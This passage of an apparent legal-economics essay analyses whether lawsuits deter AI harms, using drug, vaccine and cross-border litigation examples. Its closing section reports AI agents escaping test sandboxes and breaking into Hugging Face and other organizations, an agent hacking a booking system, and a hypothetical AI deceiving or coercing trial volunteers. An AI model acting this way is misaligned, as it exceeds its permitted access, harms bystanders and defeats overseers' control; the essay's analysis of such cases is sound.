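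Makers of generic drugs have much more protection. They must copy the brand-name label, so the Court blocked most warning claims against them in 2011 and most design claims in 2013. Generics account for about nine in ten American prescriptions, so even in the country with the most product suits, r is close to zero for most of the pills people take.

Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, argue for exempting manufacturers from product liability wherever the FDA already oversees the same conduct. Where the FDA requires more safety than the threat of lawsuits would induce, they argue, lawsuits only raise prices. They think this is common, since drug companies seldom run more trials than the FDA requires. In a related calculation, Philipson and Sun estimated that consumers would gain between $47.8 billion and $754.7 billion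 a year from such an exemption, a range too wide to support firm conclusions.

The argument is convincing for trials before approval but weaker for what a company learns later. Most drug suits allege a failure to warn, because American courts regard drugs as unavoidably risky and rarely let patients sue over a drug's design. Once a drug is on sale, the maker often sees new evidence before the FDA does, and the agency cannot enforce a minimum standard based on evidence it has not seen. The 2019 ruling gives makers a reason to give the agency that evidence. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* reports no empirical evidence that either the benefits or the harms attributed to drug lawsuits are widespread.

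Effects on prices and prescriptions are easier to find. Philipson and colleagues cite a 1997 study by the economist Richard Manning, who found that differences in liability explain much of the gap between American and Canadian drug prices. As with small planes, evidence that companies respond to lawsuits by raising prices counts against premise 2.

Stricter liability for makers can increase the use of a risky product. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) tracked prescriptions for 1,227 drugs from 1997 to 2007, while some states introduced or repealed caps on damages. Doctors prescribed over 20% more in states that capped neither punitive damages against drug companies nor pain and suffering damages against doctors than in states that capped only the punitive damages.

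Helland and colleagues explain this by how plaintiffs build a case. Plaintiffs need the doctor to testify that the drug's warning was unclear, and in return they often let the doctor pay little or nothing. They gain more from this bargain in states where they can win punitive damages from the company, so doctors there face less risk of liability and prescribe more freely. Consistent with this explanation, caps on punitive damages raised doctors' payments in medication cases by 13 to 14%. The study does not show whether patients were worse off, since some may have needed the extra drugs. But a state that shifts liability onto AI developers may similarly make the hospitals and firms that deploy their models less careful.

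Fear of blame can also lead people to choose the more dangerous drug. Viscusi asked state judges to choose for a drug company between an old drug with a known 1 in 100,000 risk of death and a new one with an estimated risk of 1 in 150,000 that might be as high as 1 in 50,000. The new drug was safer by the best estimate, but 57% of the judges chose the old one. They explained that people blame a company less for a familiar danger.

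### Vaccines before and after the 1986 law

In the early 1980s, American parents began suing over the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine, which they blamed for brain damage. Suits against three makers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984, according to *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023). Later research found little evidence that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage.

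Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, measured the cost of these suits by comparing the prices of DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, and DT, which leaves out the pertussis part. The pertussis part costs almost nothing to make. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents. By 1986 the difference was $14.58, or nearly 96% of the price of DTP. Manning attributes the whole difference to liability, although makers may also have charged more as competitors left the market.

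Many vaccine makers did leave the market. By 1986 one company made polio vaccine for the American market, one made the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and two made DTP. Kim and colleagues also blame rising production costs and a small market. More care would not have reduced the companies' legal costs much, because juries were partly judging public policy. According to Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985), two verdicts in 1984 rested on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different. Like DuPont, the vaccine makers could avoid lawsuits more easily by cutting sales than by taking more care.

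Japanese officials suspended the country's pertussis vaccine in 1975 after two infants died, and many parents then refused it. Japan introduced a vaccine with fewer side effects in 1981. American infants did not routinely get the newer type until the 1990s, even though American makers faced far more lawsuits.

Congress responded to the shortage with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Since October 1988 an injured child's family has had to claim first from a federal fund, financed by a tax on each dose. The vaccine is presumed to be the cause if the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, and caps payments for death and for pain and suffering at $250,000. A family that rejects the decision can still sue the maker, but only on narrow grounds. From 1989 to 2009 the fund compensated 2,355 claims, with an average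 payment of about $1 million. Before the Act, the average claim paid $420,185, and makers spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached a patient.

The pre-tax price of DTP fell by 34% after inflation between 1988 and 1995, while the prices of two vaccines that had attracted few lawsuits rose or stayed level. Kim and colleagues compared vaccines covered by the Act with other vaccines from 1980 to 1995 and found that the Act increased production but had little effect on the development of new vaccines. Extending Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to cover some vaccines increased production by three to six times as much as the Act did, and it also encouraged development.

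Studies conflict on whether vaccines became safer after the fund was created. Philipson and colleagues found 15.4 reports of adverse events per 100,000 doses for five vaccines from before the fund and 9.3 for eight later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Is de-litigation associated with a change in product safety*, DeLong (2013) compared 8 earlier vaccines with 21 later ones and found twice as many adverse events among the later group. The reporting system began in 1990, so neither comparison includes reports from the years when parents could sue freely. Both studies also compare vaccines for different diseases, and doctors tend to report more problems with new products. The Act may have made vaccines slightly safer or slightly more dangerous without either study detecting it.

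### When a fund pays

The American vaccine fund is a no-fault fund, which compensates injured people whether or not anyone was careless or the product was defective. Japan created a broader no-fault fund after thalidomide and after another drug, clioquinol, damaged the nerves of thousands of patients. Since 1980 it has paid compensation for serious illness, disability or death caused by properly used medicines. It excludes some drugs with severe known side effects, such as many cancer drugs. It also excludes cases where someone else is clearly liable, so a patient with a strong claim against a careless maker still has to pursue the maker.

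Every drug company in Japan pays a levy based on its sales, and a company whose drug causes an injury pays extra. The larger the extra payment, the more deterrence remains. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for injuries from one drug, and its maker has 5% of the market. With a levy on sales alone, the maker bears $0.5 million and r is 0.05. If the maker must repay a quarter of the $10 million itself and the levy covers the rest, it bears about $2.9 million and r is 0.29.

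The American vaccine tax once reflected risk, though only by type of vaccine. Until the late 1990s it was $4.56 on a dose of DTP and $0.06 on a dose of DT. A company that made its DTP safer than a rival's still paid the same tax. Congress later replaced these rates with a flat $0.75 for each disease that a dose covers, so the tax now gives manufacturers almost no reason to be careful.

Vaccine makers still face pressures other than lawsuits. The FDA inspects factories, and governments and hospitals buy most vaccines and know far more about quality than ordinary customers do. In 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, Wyeth's vaccine against a stomach infection in infants. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated babies. Officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and Wyeth withdrew it that October, little more than a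 year after approval. Vioxx, whose maker had no such protection from lawsuits, stayed on sale for five years. The kind of injury probably explains much of the difference. Bowel blockages are rare in infants, so 15 cases stood out. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so it took a large trial to show that Vioxx was causing more of them.

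## Which country's law reaches an AI model used worldwide

Merck sold Vioxx through local companies and pharmacies, so patients in most countries could sue someone in their own country. An AI developer can serve millions of people in a country where it has no office, staff or bank account. Premise 4 is that a country's law reaches the developers whose products do harm there. This requires a court to apply that country's law and have jurisdiction over the developer, meaning the power to bind it. The victim must then be able to enforce the judgment where the developer has its money.

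### Whose law applies

Courts in every EU country except Denmark choose the law for cross-border torts under *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II. The law of the country where the damage occurs generally applies, wherever the defendant acted. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. In either case, a court can apply another country's law if the case is clearly much more closely connected with that country.

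Product liability has its own rule. The court looks first to the country where the victim lives, then to the one where the product was acquired, and then to the one where the damage occurred. It applies the law of the first of these where the product was on the market. If a Frenchwoman on holiday in Spain follows an American chatbot's medical advice and falls ill there, the general rule leads to Spanish law, while the product rule leads to French law, provided that the chatbot is on the market in France. The law of the developer's own country applies only if the developer could not reasonably have foreseen that the product, or one of the same type, would be on the market in the country whose law would otherwise apply.

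A developer can't avoid Rome II's rules by writing California law into its terms of service. Rome II lets only businesses choose in advance which law will govern tort claims between them. They must negotiate the choice freely, and it cannot affect the rights of third parties. A bank that licenses a model could accept California law for its own claims against the developer, but not for its customers' claims. Rome II does not cover defamation or privacy.

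American courts follow their own state's rules for choosing which law applies. About ten states still apply the law of the place of injury. Most others start from it in injury cases but can prefer another state's law if that state has a stronger connection. California compares what each state or country would lose if the court ignored its law. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), California's supreme court refused to apply a Mexican limit on damages to the death of a Mexican man in a car crash, because Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants from Mexican families. That reasoning helps foreign families who sue a Californian developer, although the crash in *Hurtado* happened in California.

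### Foreign families in Californian courts

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, without telling the police, and the shooter had opened a second one. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with a severe brain injury, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March, but soon withdrew that suit and filed another in federal court in California (Mach, *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, 2026). By mid-November there were 41 such suits (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The government of British Columbia also sued in California, though it could have used its own courts (Jamaica Observer, *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada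 school shooting*, 2026).

John Rice, a lawyer for the families, told Mach that the damages available in Canada are "massively dwarfed" by those in California. He put Canada's cap on damages for pain and suffering at about C$475,000 and its largest punitive award at C$1.5 million. British Columbia's wrongful death law mainly replaces the money the dead person would have provided. According to McIntyre, the families say some of them could recover little more than funeral costs there. Children seldom support anyone financially, so the recovery share r for a child's death could be close to zero in British Columbia.

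OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suits under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets an American court turn away a case that belongs abroad. The judge must decide whether an adequate foreign court is available and whether private and public interests favor it. Judges should use the doctrine sparingly, according to the federal ruling in *Cong v. Zhao* (CounselStack, 2025). But in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court held that less generous law abroad is not normally a reason to keep a case, so the families of people killed in a Scottish air crash could not insist on suing the American manufacturers in the United States.

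OpenAI argues that the Tumbler Ridge cases depend on British Columbia's police, schools, gun laws and mental health care, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. MLex (2026) reports in *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* that much of the evidence is also in Canada, where a Californian court cannot compel witnesses to testify. The families reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California.

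It is hard to predict whether an American court will hear a foreign plaintiff's claim. A New Jersey court turned away foreign Vioxx claims. In 2017, a California appeal court told a trial judge to reconsider a refusal to dismiss or pause a British Columbia cyclist's suit, according to Justia's *Fox Factory, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The cyclist had crashed in Canada on a bicycle with Californian parts. The Tumbler Ridge families have a better argument for suing in California, because they object to a decision that OpenAI's staff made there, while the cyclist's suit was over a part that failed in Canada. The families' suits were still in California in early December, when the judge ordered the release of the shooter's chats with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

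OpenAI took the opposite position when Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario for copyright infringement, arguing that the case belonged in an American court. Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). Canadian courts are therefore willing to hear at least some claims against an American developer, and the Tumbler Ridge families chose California for the money, not because they lacked a court at home.

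Other foreign families have also sued in California. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a state court there over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In October the parents of a Chinese national, Bowen Wan, did the same (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They allege that ChatGPT planned how she would stop taking her epilepsy medicine and advised her not to tell her doctor (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

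The Wan case is weaker evidence that victims abroad seek out American courts, because Wan appears to have died in Washington state, where she had worked for Amazon. But the choice of state may matter as much as the choice of country, because her parents want punitive damages, which Washington law generally forbids.

These cases show that some foreign victims can raise r by suing in the developer's home country, but not how many. Tumbler Ridge drew worldwide attention and experienced lawyers on both sides of the border, but someone in Indonesia who loses $3,000 after bad advice from a chatbot is unlikely to find a Californian lawyer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead.

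### One model, many courts

For a developer that offers the same model everywhere, r is the average of the national values, weighted by where its users are:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of users in the first country and r₁ is the recovery share there. Suppose 60% of users live in a country where r is 0.8 and 40% in one where it is 0.1. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The $2 million precaution from the first section, which prevents $4 million of expected harm, is worthwhile for a maker once r reaches 0.5. The developer therefore takes it, which also protects users in the second country. A developer that sold only in the second country would save just $0.4 million in liability, so it would not take the precaution.

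The protection is fragile because the average falls below 0.5 once the first country has less than about 57% of users. A developer that grows quickly in countries where people rarely sue could drop the precaution for everyone, including users in the country with the tougher courts.

The weights should also strictly be shares of expected harm, not shares of users. If people in the second country face 1.5 times the risk, perhaps because they use the model in place of a doctor, each country accounts for half the harm and the average is 0.45. Access to foreign courts could raise the average again. If one in five of the second country's victims could sue in the first country and recover at its rate, r for the second country would rise from 0.1 to 0.24 and the average to 0.52.

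### Different versions for different countries

Developers do not have to offer the same product everywhere. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after the country's privacy regulator intervened, and restored it with an age check and clearer privacy information. In 2024 Meta's license for its Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. Regulation rather than lawsuits prompted both decisions, but a developer could respond in the same way to countries where lawsuits are expensive.

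If the $2 million precaution is a second system that checks each answer, its cost is proportional to use. With 60% of users in the first country, checking answers there costs $1.2 million and saves the developer $1.92 million (0.8 × $2.4 million). Checking answers in the second country costs $0.8 million and saves the developer only $0.16 million. The developer therefore gains most by using the system only in the first country, which leaves $1.6 million of preventable harm in the second.

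Separate versions can also protect people a single version would not. If each country had half the users, the average r would be 0.45, and a developer with one global version would leave the system out. With separate versions, it would pay $1 million to run the system in the first country and save $1.6 million.

Developers can vary some precautions by country more easily than others. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes every copy, and training a second model for countries with weak courts would usually cost more than it saved. Filters, age checks and warnings are easy to vary. Since the shooting, OpenAI has promised better detection of banned users who return and procedures for referring threats to the police, according to The News International. Software that detects returning users can run everywhere at little extra cost, but referrals require staff who know which police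 force to call and what local law allows. A developer could easily hire those staff first in countries where it fears being sued.

### Collecting the money

Most American states enforce foreign money judgments if the foreign court had jurisdiction and its procedure was fair. A German who wins damages in a German court can therefore usually collect from a Californian developer, even one with no assets in Europe.

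Foreign courts enforce American judgments less readily because they often include punitive damages. In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court refused to enforce the $1,125,000 punitive part of a Californian judgment against a Japanese company, Mansei Kogyo, which also included about $425,000 in compensation. Rome II also allows courts to refuse to apply a foreign law that would produce excessive punitive damages. Chinese courts first enforced an American money judgment in 2017 and have enforced few since.

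An American verdict is hard to enforce against a developer that has neither assets nor paying customers in the United States. A developer with American customers but no other assets there still has a reason to pay, because a court can seize what those customers owe it.

### Chinese models on American machines

Some Chinese developers are close to that position because they let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. American companies run models such as Alibaba's Qwen on their own machines. The developer may receive no payment, and it cannot see what users ask or withdraw the copies if it later finds a fault.

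If a foreign AI model harms someone in the United States, the easiest defendant to sue is the American company that deployed it, because it has assets in the country and a company that builds a faulty component into its product is generally liable for the whole product. Tran describes the reverse case, in which a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American open model such as Meta's Llama. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

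The victim could try to sue the Chinese developer in the United States, but jurisdiction is a serious obstacle. In *Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker lost four fingers in a metal-cutting machine made in England. The US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over the manufacturer, which had sold through an independent American distributor and had not targeted that state. A developer that posts free weights for the whole world has arguably done even less to target New Jersey. A developer that also sells American customers direct access to its model is easier to sue.

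A victim might instead sue the website that distributed the weights. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a Californian appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded and burned its buyer, even though a Hong Kong company had sold it through the site. The Texas Supreme Court ruled the opposite way the next year, in a case about a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control, because Amazon had never owned the product. The argument for holding a site liable is weaker if it hosts free weights, since it does not take a cut of each sale as Amazon does. The EU holds importers liable for some foreign products, but a free download may have no obvious importer.

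When courts cannot reach the developer, the deployers bear the legal cost, although the developer may be best placed to prevent the harm. Suppose 20 American companies run the same Chinese model, and the $2 million precaution would prevent $4 million in expected harm, $200,000 of it from each company's use. At r = 0.8, each company would save $160,000, far less than the precaution costs. Together they would save $3.2 million, but none has a reason to pay for the others. Each would pay $100,000 for its own filter if one existed that prevented the same harm. A precaution that only the original developer can take, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, depends on that developer's own r, which may come almost entirely from Chinese courts.

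American law could still influence the Chinese developer through its users' choices. Each of the 20 companies would pay up to $160,000 more for a model if it could tell that the precaution was already included. A developer that charges for its model therefore has a reason to make it safer. One that gives its weights away gains nothing directly, though it may want American companies to keep choosing its models.

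## AI harms that lawsuits deter poorly

Premise 5 is that courts can trace AI harms, set damages and collect the money. Courts could usually do this for cars, hip implants and painkillers, because the injured person had used a product whose maker was able to pay. Some AI harms are similar, including the deaths over which families are suing OpenAI, and the lessons from older products mostly apply to them. The premise fails for a disaster that costs more than the developer can pay. It is doubtful for dangers that only the developer can investigate and for harm to people who never used the model.

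### Disasters larger than the developer

If a developer worth $1 trillion causes a disaster that costs $10 trillion, the recovery share r is at most 0.1, even if every victim sues and wins. Suppose a six-month delay would cost the developer $10 billion and cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would reduce society's expected losses by $50 billion but the developer's expected liability by only $5 billion, so the developer releases the model on time. A country whose juries award larger damages cannot change this, because the delay pays only if r is at least 0.2, and the developer's worth limits r to 0.1.

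Smaller companies reach this limit sooner. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December the company said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform. If its chatbots had done $320 million of harm and victims received the whole bid, r would again be about 0.1, unless insurers or other defendants also paid.

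Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. It could easily pay for the kinds of injury that have reached courts so far. In a $10 trillion disaster, its r (the share of the harm it could pay for) would be at most 0.175, and probably much lower, because its market value mostly reflects expected profits and would collapse after the disaster.

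The choice between strict liability and negligence matters more near this limit. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of harm. The table shows what each level of safety would cost society and the developer, including safety measures and expected harm.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Developer's total under strict liability |
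|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but under strict liability the developer takes only the basic ones because it can lose no more than $5 billion. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced measures as reasonable, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence for catastrophic risks.

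Negligence's advantage over strict liability depends on where courts set the standard of care. If they require the comprehensive measures, complying costs $200 million, and the developer does better by taking only the basic measures and accepting a 1% chance of bankruptcy. Negligence then works no better than strict liability.

A developer that already owes more than it can pay may also become more reckless. Suppose it has $5 billion and expects to lose an $8 billion lawsuit. Rushing out a new model has a 20% chance of earning $10 billion and an 80% chance of losing $4 billion, an average loss of $1.2 billion. The owners will get nothing if the company avoids the risk, but rushing gives them a 20% chance of keeping $7 billion. Ramakrishnan worries that a frontier developer in financial trouble would respond by racing faster.

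### Charging for near misses

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for advanced AI and for punitive damages when a small accident reveals a risk too large to insure. The punitive damages would make the developer pay for that risk before a disaster, while it still can. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The developer can easily compensate those who fall ill. But the accident also shows that the developer misjudged what its system would do, and the same mistake in another setting could have done far more harm.

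Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $10 trillion disaster and a 1 in 20 chance of a small accident with the same cause. A developer worth $1 trillion could not pay $9 trillion of the disaster's damages, so its expected liability would be $900 million less than the expected harm. Courts could close that gap by adding $18 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, which the developer could afford.

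American law now limits such awards. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the volunteers lost $10 million between them, $18 billion would be 1,800 times their compensation. Legislators could impose a fine instead, but they would also have to choose the amount. If the chance of disaster were really 1 in 100,000, the right sum would be $1.8 billion, and there is no accident record from which to estimate that chance.

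The remedy also works only if a small accident comes first. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 20, the punitive award would have to be $900 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. Some disasters, such as the theft of a model by people who want to build a weapon, might happen without a related accident first.

Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's case for strict liability. Weil argues that negligence covers only missing precautions, so it does not apply to a developer that took every known precaution and still released a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's supreme court accepted similar reasoning in 2014, when it held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had argued in court that its model's behavior was impossible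 to predict or prevent. The developers all say they took reasonable precautions, and a negligence trial is meant to decide whether they did.

Strict liability would also make developers pay for misuse of models whose benefits go mostly to others. A freely available model that finds software flaws may help a few attackers and many more defenders, but its developer earns little from the defenders. Under a negligence rule, a court can weigh the benefits to defenders when deciding whether the release was unreasonable.

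### Tests that become evidence

An $18 billion penalty for a small accident would give developers a strong reason to hide it. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary liability already has a milder version of this effect. A test that reveals a danger can help plaintiffs prove that the model caused their injury. It can also prove that the developer knew about the danger, which makes punitive damages possible. Chemical companies have the same reason to avoid studying their products, but regulators can order them to run tests. Frontier developers face much weaker requirements, and they know more about their models than anyone outside the company.

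Suppose a flaw would do $200 million of harm and r is 0.4. A developer that never looks for the flaw then expects to pay $80 million. If the repair costs $20 million, finding the flaw saves the developer $60 million, which gives it a strong reason to test. If the only repair is to retrain the model for $100 million, a developer that finds the flaw must either retrain or leave the flaw in place and risk punitive damages. Both options are expected to cost more than the $80 million it would expect to pay if it never looked, so it has a reason not to test, even though the repair would prevent twice its cost in harm. Lawsuits therefore discourage testing most where repairs are expensive, which may include the worst dangers.

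Lawsuits can also favor a riskier way of releasing a model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers keeps records of how people use it, so the victims of a cyberattack may be able to prove that the attacker used the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the victims will often have no such proof. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury may find the decision to publish the weights careless. Strict liability doesn't depend on whether that decision was careless, which is another reason Ramakrishnan doubts that it would solve the problem.

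Testing can also help a developer defend itself in court. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company responded that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. This defense is most useful under negligence, where careful testing can defeat the claim.

Lawsuits reveal hidden information, as one did with the General Motors ignition switch. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawsuits help start car recalls, and notes that families suing OpenAI have alleged that it squeezed months of safety testing into a week. But a plaintiff can investigate only after someone has been hurt. If a danger has not yet injured anyone, such as a model that could help design a biological weapon, no lawsuit uncovers it, and the developer still has a reason not to look for it.

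Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could add damages for developers that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or that hired no independent evaluators. In the example above, an expected penalty of slightly more than $20 million for failing to investigate would make testing the cheaper choice, if the test cost little. Legislators could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe, since directors could otherwise walk away from a bankrupt company. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough and wants regulators to require the investigations in advance.

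### When liability lowers safety spending

Even for everyday errors that any developer can afford, more liability does not always buy more safety. The model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* separates the costs of accidents that safety training can reduce from those that remain however much a company trains. In the model, a provider sells access to competing firms, and their total safety investment rises and falls with

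M × b

Here b is the cost of the reducible accidents for each unit sold. M is the margin, meaning the most a customer would pay for a unit minus all the costs that safety work cannot remove. If a new law makes the provider liable as well, it adds b₂ to the reducible costs and a₂ to the irreducible ones, and the product becomes

(M − a₂) × (b + b₂)

Liability raises safety investment through b₂, the reducible costs it adds, because each accident avoided saves more money. It lowers investment through a₂, the irreducible costs it adds, because they make the business less profitable. Investment rises with the margin multiplied by reducible costs. With a margin of $50 and reducible costs of $2, that product is 100. A law that adds $1 of reducible costs and $10 of irreducible costs cuts the margin to $40 and raises the product to 120. If the law adds $20 of irreducible costs instead, the product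 falls to 90 and companies invest less in safety than before. With b₂ at $1, the two effects balance when a₂ is about $16.70.

Tsoy concludes that the direct effect dominates when safety work can remove most of the new costs. A rule that makes developers liable for dangerous medical advice probably meets this condition, because training can reduce such advice. Legal costs that a company faces however careful it is, like those that drove DuPont out of the implant business, count towards a₂.

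Safety investment may not change if the law only moves existing liability from the firms that deploy a model to its developer. Suppose a travel agency pays $3 per booking for its chatbot's mistakes, and a court ruling shifts $2 of that to the developer. The developer raises its fee by $2 per booking, and safety investment and profits stay the same. Whether legislators make the developer or the deployer liable may therefore mostly affect prices.

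This holds only if both sides can pay and can renegotiate the fee. If the agency is a startup with no assets, victims could not have collected the $3 from it, so shifting liability to the provider raises r and should make the model safer. A developer that gives away its weights has no fee to raise.

### What insurers add and what they exclude

Insurance can make a company answerable for more than it owns. A developer with $1 billion in assets and $10 billion of cover pays for the larger risk through its premiums, before anyone is hurt. But insurance also creates moral hazard, a weaker incentive to be careful when someone else bears the cost. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the incentive from premiums outweighs moral hazard.

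Insurers improve safety when they inspect policyholders, charge careful ones less and refuse cover to those that ignore basic precautions. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Others have underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout expects insurers to do the most good with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent those. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from this conclusion, though it did not fund the research.

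The $2 million precaution from the first section would cut a fully insured developer's expected payments by $3.2 million at r = 0.8, but that saving goes to the insurer. The developer takes the precaution if the insurer lowers its premium by $3 million in return, but not if every developer pays the same premium.

An insurer may still prefer to spend the money on lawyers. If the $3.2 million saving arrives over four years and the policy lasts one, the insurer can count on only $0.8 million of it, since the developer may then switch to a rival. A better legal defense reduces what the insurer pays on claims it already has. Cyber insurance suggests that favoring legal defense can hinder prevention. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how the lawyers who manage the response to a data breach, often on an insurer's recommendation, discourage investigators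 from writing down what went wrong, because plaintiffs might obtain the report. The hacked company then learns less about how to prevent the next breach.

Many insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude injuries and losses arising from generative AI from general business policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader clause that excludes almost any use of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million, which is 0.003% of the losses from a $10 trillion disaster. All American property and liability insurers together have roughly $1 trillion in capital, so no policy could cover a disaster of that size.

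Insurance could still help with disasters that cause billions in losses. Trout thinks the market will not provide this cover on its own and proposes that governments require it, preferably from one specialist insurer that the large developers own jointly. Each developer would then have a reason to check the others' safety, since it would share the cost of their accidents. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the company would still bear the risk itself.

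### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one, when an agent escaped from the test environment and got onto the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). It also got into accounts at four other services, using one to relay its traffic and another to store data, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during similar tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

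Product liability fits this harm badly because it covers only products that a company sells or distributes. OpenAI was using the models itself, and Hugging Face was a bystander. Ramakrishnan notes the same gap when a thief steals a model or a developer lends one to a careless tester. Buyers can do little about such risks because they may never learn how a developer runs its internal tests. Lawsuits would therefore be most useful for these harms, but product liability, the usual claim, is not available.

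Negligence is the most likely route for victims, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. They would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. But a hacked company may lose no data and still spend heavily on finding out what happened, and Ramakrishnan argues that tort law currently offers no compensation for that. In 2003 California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of emails through its system, because the emails had not damaged it. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could borrow from computer crime law to create a new duty of care. They could also let a jury infer carelessness whenever a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

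The federal computer crime law also allows civil suits, but it requires intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told the agent to break in. The first lawsuit over the intrusion uses California's equivalent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed it in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The nonprofit relies on a state rule, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

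Hugging Face did not bring the suit. It may have settled its losses privately or decided they were too small to sue over. Either way, the public lawsuit is a poor measure of what OpenAI expects to pay. Smaller intrusions are even less likely to reach a court. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost the place would spend far more on a lawyer than the class was worth.

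OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their intrusions, although each account could help a plaintiff. This is weak evidence against the strongest version of Ramakrishnan's argument, since the companies they had broken into might have traced the attacks anyway. The disclosures also make later negligence claims easier, because a developer whose agent escapes from a test can no longer say that the escape was unforeseeable.

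## The United States

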